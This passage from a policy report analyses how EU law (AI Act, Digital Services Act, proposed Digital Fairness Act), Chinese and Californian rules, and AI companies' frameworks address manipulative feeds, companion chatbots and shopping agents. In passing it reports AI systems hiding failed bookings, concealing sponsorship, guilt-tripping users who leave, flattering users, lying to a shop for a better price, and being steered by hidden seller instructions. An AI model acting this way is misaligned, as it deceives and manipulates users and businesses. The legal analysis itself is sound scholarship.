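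3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts as a fifth condition.

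The European Commission interprets "purposefully" to include manipulation that a system learned from its training data, or because manipulative answers received better human feedback, even if no person intended it. The ban would therefore cover the assistant that learned to hide failed bookings in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, if the harm were serious enough. The Commission exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the company took suitable precautions against likely significant harm, but it doesn't explain how to distinguish incidental manipulation from learned manipulation.

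For the third condition, an authority only has to prove that the technique was capable of changing people's behaviour, not that it did. The authority normally considers the average member of the affected group, but it can consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. This could matter a great deal, because a model that misleads only 2% of its users may treat the average user well.

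Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities weigh its severity, scale and duration, whether it can be reversed, and how vulnerable the victims are. They also consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and tried to prevent it. Because this is an objective standard, a company shouldn't be able to escape the ban by choosing not to check for harm.

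A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. The European Commission argues that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. It describes its guidelines as non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

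The ban already applies. Amendments in July 2026 delayed many duties for high-risk systems and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that the amendments also added two bans to Article 5 that apply from December 2, 2026, but these concern sexual imagery, not the manipulation of users.

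### A feed that changes its users by accident

Suppose a feed learns to show partisan items because users who become more partisan click more, as in the ten-step example. Nobody at the company intended this or knows about it.

On the Commission's reading, the company's ignorance is no defence, but the authority would still have to show that the feed used a manipulative technique. The Commission's examples include images that flash too quickly to notice and messages tailored to a person's weaknesses. Choosing the order of ordinary posts is less obviously such a technique. The Commission counts personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when they rest on transparent algorithms, users' preferences and user controls, and most platforms would say that theirs do. A company whose feed ranks posts by how likely users are to click on them next could also argue that any lasting change in those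 users is incidental.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering could help here, but an authority would need the platform's model and data to apply it.

Even if a test proved exactly what a feed had learned, an authority would still have to show significant harm for the ban to apply. The guidelines treat opinions as part of a person's free choice, but the main types of harm they list are injuries to health, property or finances. Broader harm to society can add to these in some cases. The shifts in political attitudes that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X could matter in an election, but it would be hard to find a single participant who had suffered significant harm. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover such a feed.

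### A companion app that discourages leaving

A companion app that pleads with departing users is an easier case to investigate. The user has just said she wants to leave, and the transcript records how the chatbot tried to stop her. An authority could probably establish which technique the app used and how it affected her behaviour without examining the model.

Harm is again the obstacle. Someone who fell every night for the "one more thing" message that De Freitas and colleagues tested would lose about eight hours a year. That is a nuisance, but the European Commission's example of a banned companion app is much worse, as it makes people emotionally dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour. The ban doesn't cover the Commission's other example, a companion app that uses human-like design to increase engagement but doesn't otherwise manipulate users or risk serious harm. The apps in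 the study fall somewhere between the two.

To apply the ban to such an app, an authority would need evidence of harm over months and would have to link that harm to the chatbot's behaviour. The guidelines exclude harm caused by outside factors the company couldn't foresee, such as events in the user's personal life. Many people turn to a companion chatbot because they are already unhappy, so companies could often argue that outside factors caused the harm.

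The EU AI Act gives children stronger protection. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only when significant harm is likely, but unlike the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a), it doesn't require proof that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. Loneliness alone doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), although Article 5(1)(a) may cover its exploitation.

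Consumer law may offer a better route for adults. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. A misleading or aggressive practice can break it if it is likely to change a consumer's "transactional decision". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission's new proposal would count continuing to use a service as such a decision, which confirms an interpretation that had developed over the years. On that interpretation, a chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for leaving could break the law even if it delays her by only a minute.

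### What platforms owe their users

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 25 forbids them from deceiving or manipulating users through their interface design, and Article 27 requires them to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (Article 38), and assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those from their recommenders (Articles 34 and 35).

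The last of these duties avoids much of the difficulty with the AI Act. The Commission can act because a platform failed to take a risk seriously, without having to identify a victim or show what a feed has learned. This makes the DSA the more promising law for dealing with a feed that changes its users by accident.

The right to a feed without profiling probably protects people less than it seems to. On X, switching to the chronological feed didn't reverse the ranked feed's political influence, apparently because people still followed the accounts the ranked feed had led them to. Platforms can also make the option awkward to use. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling.

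Enforcement has been slow. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, €120 million against X, partly because the design of X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users about which accounts it had verified. In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over addictive design. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports a similar finding against Facebook and Instagram in July 2026 over infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. A preliminary finding gives the company a chance to respond and carries no fine.

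Companion apps mostly fall outside these rules. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot generally doesn't do that.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. The Act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It was still a proposal at the end of November, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the member states' governments had yet to take positions. Its rules would start to apply 12 months after the final law enters into force.

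Article 10 of the EU's draft Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every business with an online interface. A blacklist would name designs that are always unfair. According to The Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the blacklist includes pre-ticked boxes for extra products and false claims about popularity or low stock. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

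Article 17 covers digital products that foreseeably encourage excessive use. These products would have to let users turn off features that encourage them to continue, such as autoplay, unrelated notifications and simulated relationships. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that these features include persistent prompts to keep talking to a chatbot. An authority would therefore need to check only whether the article covers the product and whether users can turn the features off.

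Some members of the European Parliament think an off switch for addictive features is too weak. Kathleen Van Brempt, quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, objects that the switch leaves responsibility with users whose self-control the design is meant to undermine. Her group wants these features to stay off until a user turns them on. This seems the better default, because the people who most need an off switch may be the least likely to look for it.

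The table compares what an authority has to show under each rule.

| Rule | Who it covers | What an authority has to show | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Suppliers and professional users of AI systems | A manipulative technique, distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses that deal with consumers | An unfair practice likely to change a consumer's decision | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, in coordinated cross-border cases |
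| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms | An interface that deceives or manipulates users | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | The largest platforms and search engines | Failure to assess or reduce a systemic risk | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Businesses whose digital products foreseeably encourage excessive use | No effective way to turn the features off | 6% of worldwide turnover, in cases the Commission investigates |

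### Agents that buy

Article 26 of the proposal covers software that can enter into contracts for consumers. As William Fry describes it, a consumer would choose, when she first uses an agent, whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get her confirmation, whichever setting she chose.

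This rule addresses the undisclosed sponsorship that Wu and colleagues found in their flight-booking tests. It also gives companies a reason to avoid commissions, since only an agent without a conflict of interest could buy without asking for confirmation. But an agent that earns commission on most purchases would constantly ask, which could weaken the safeguard. The article also excludes financial services, so it would not have applied to the payday loans that chatbots promoted in Maier and colleagues' tests.

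The proposal is less clear about sellers that manipulate the agent, for example with hidden instructions like those in Microsoft's simulated market. Article 10 protects consumers from deceptive interfaces, but William Fry points out that it doesn't mention agents as targets. The general rules on unfair practices might apply, depending on whether the agent's decision counts as the consumer's own.

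### Who answers when an agent misleads someone?

A business usually can't avoid liability by blaming its chatbot. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about its bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

It is harder to say who is responsible when a consumer's agent misleads a business. Suppose a user tells her agent to get the best price on boots, and the agent falsely tells the shop that a competitor has offered them for £20 less. The user didn't ask for a lie and never saw the message. The company that runs the agent didn't choose the words either, and it may have licensed the model from someone else.

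The Digital Fairness Act proposal, as William Fry reads it, treats an agent's actions as its user's, but it leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law. The EU's 27 national legal systems would therefore determine who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction. The AI Act exempts people who use an agent for purely personal purposes from the duties of professional users, but the provider's duties still apply.

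In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of whose act it is when it lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's Comet shopping agent. On the evidence before it, the court held that, under a federal computer misuse law, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. The ruling concerns access, so it doesn't settle who is liable for what an agent tells a shop.

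Holding the user liable for the lie about the boots seems harsh, because she had no practical way to prevent it. It would be better to let the shop claim from the company that offers the agent, and to let that company recover its costs from the model's supplier if the supplier was at fault. Article 36 of the proposal would create a similar chain for unfair online practices. A business that has to pay for such a practice could claim against partners whose conduct contributed to it, including software suppliers. But this right wouldn't help a consumer whose agent had lied.

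### China and the United States

China regulates human-like chatbots directly, through rules that took effect on July 15, 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft required providers to give users an easy way to leave and prohibited them from obstructing users who wanted to leave. Under such a rule, an authority could act against a provider whose chatbot answers a goodbye by trying to keep the user in the conversation, without measuring how this affected the user.

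California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, mainly covers disclosure and crises. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators removed from the bill a requirement that operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, so the law has no general rule against chatbots making adults feel guilty for saying goodbye.

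American courts have also begun to consider addictive design. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have argued that the design itself is defective. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded damages to a young woman who said their platforms had harmed her mental health since childhood. The verdict shows that a jury can accept this causal claim, but it doesn't bind other courts, and each plaintiff must still prove their own injury. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit allowed most of a California law restricting addictive feeds for minors to stand. The law applies without proof that a particular child was harmed.

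### What AI companies have promised

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework, which calls for extra safeguards when models reach certain capabilities. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Applying it requires considerable judgement, because in the company's experiments Gemini changed people's stated beliefs more than their behaviour.

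In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and its terms of use, which restrict political campaigning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, has no threshold for persuasion either. Anthropic relies on its usage policy and on a "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave. The constitution tells Claude not to influence people by bypassing their reason, and suggests that it is a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing an attempt to influence someone.

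Behavioural rules cover everyday manipulation, such as flattery or an undisclosed sponsor, that would never reach Google DeepMind's threshold. But reaching a threshold can at least delay a release, whereas a company that finds its model breaking a behavioural rule can decide for itself how much that matters. OpenAI already had a published rule against sycophancy when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

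The EU has made this difference between the companies less important. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three have signed, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess.

### A limit on agency

Chan and colleagues propose setting a threshold of agency above which companies could not deploy systems in certain sectors. A regulator could apply this rule before release, without having to prove intent, a manipulative technique or harm, the three points that make the AI Act's ban hard to use.

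The main difficulty is deciding how agentic a system is, because the four characteristics of agency don't combine into a single scale. A regulator that gave more weight to planning would restrict long-term feeds first, while one that gave more weight to direct impact would start with shopping agents. Regulators would also have to assess each version of a product, since adding a tool or removing a request for approval could put it over the limit.

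A threshold could also miss many manipulative systems. A companion chatbot that only writes replies would score low on direct impact, and a feed that optimizes only for the next click would score low on planning. The rule might also block a capable agent that could cancel subscriptions or ignore sales pressure for the user. Companies could stay below the threshold by adding confirmation requests that users approve without reading.

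Regulators could avoid some of these problems by limiting particular powers instead of agency as a whole. They might forbid children's feeds from maximising long-term engagement, or require approval before an agent deletes a company's records. Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act proposal already does this. It regulates the power to conclude contracts and restricts it most when the agent's provider has a conflict of interest, however agentic the system is in other respects.
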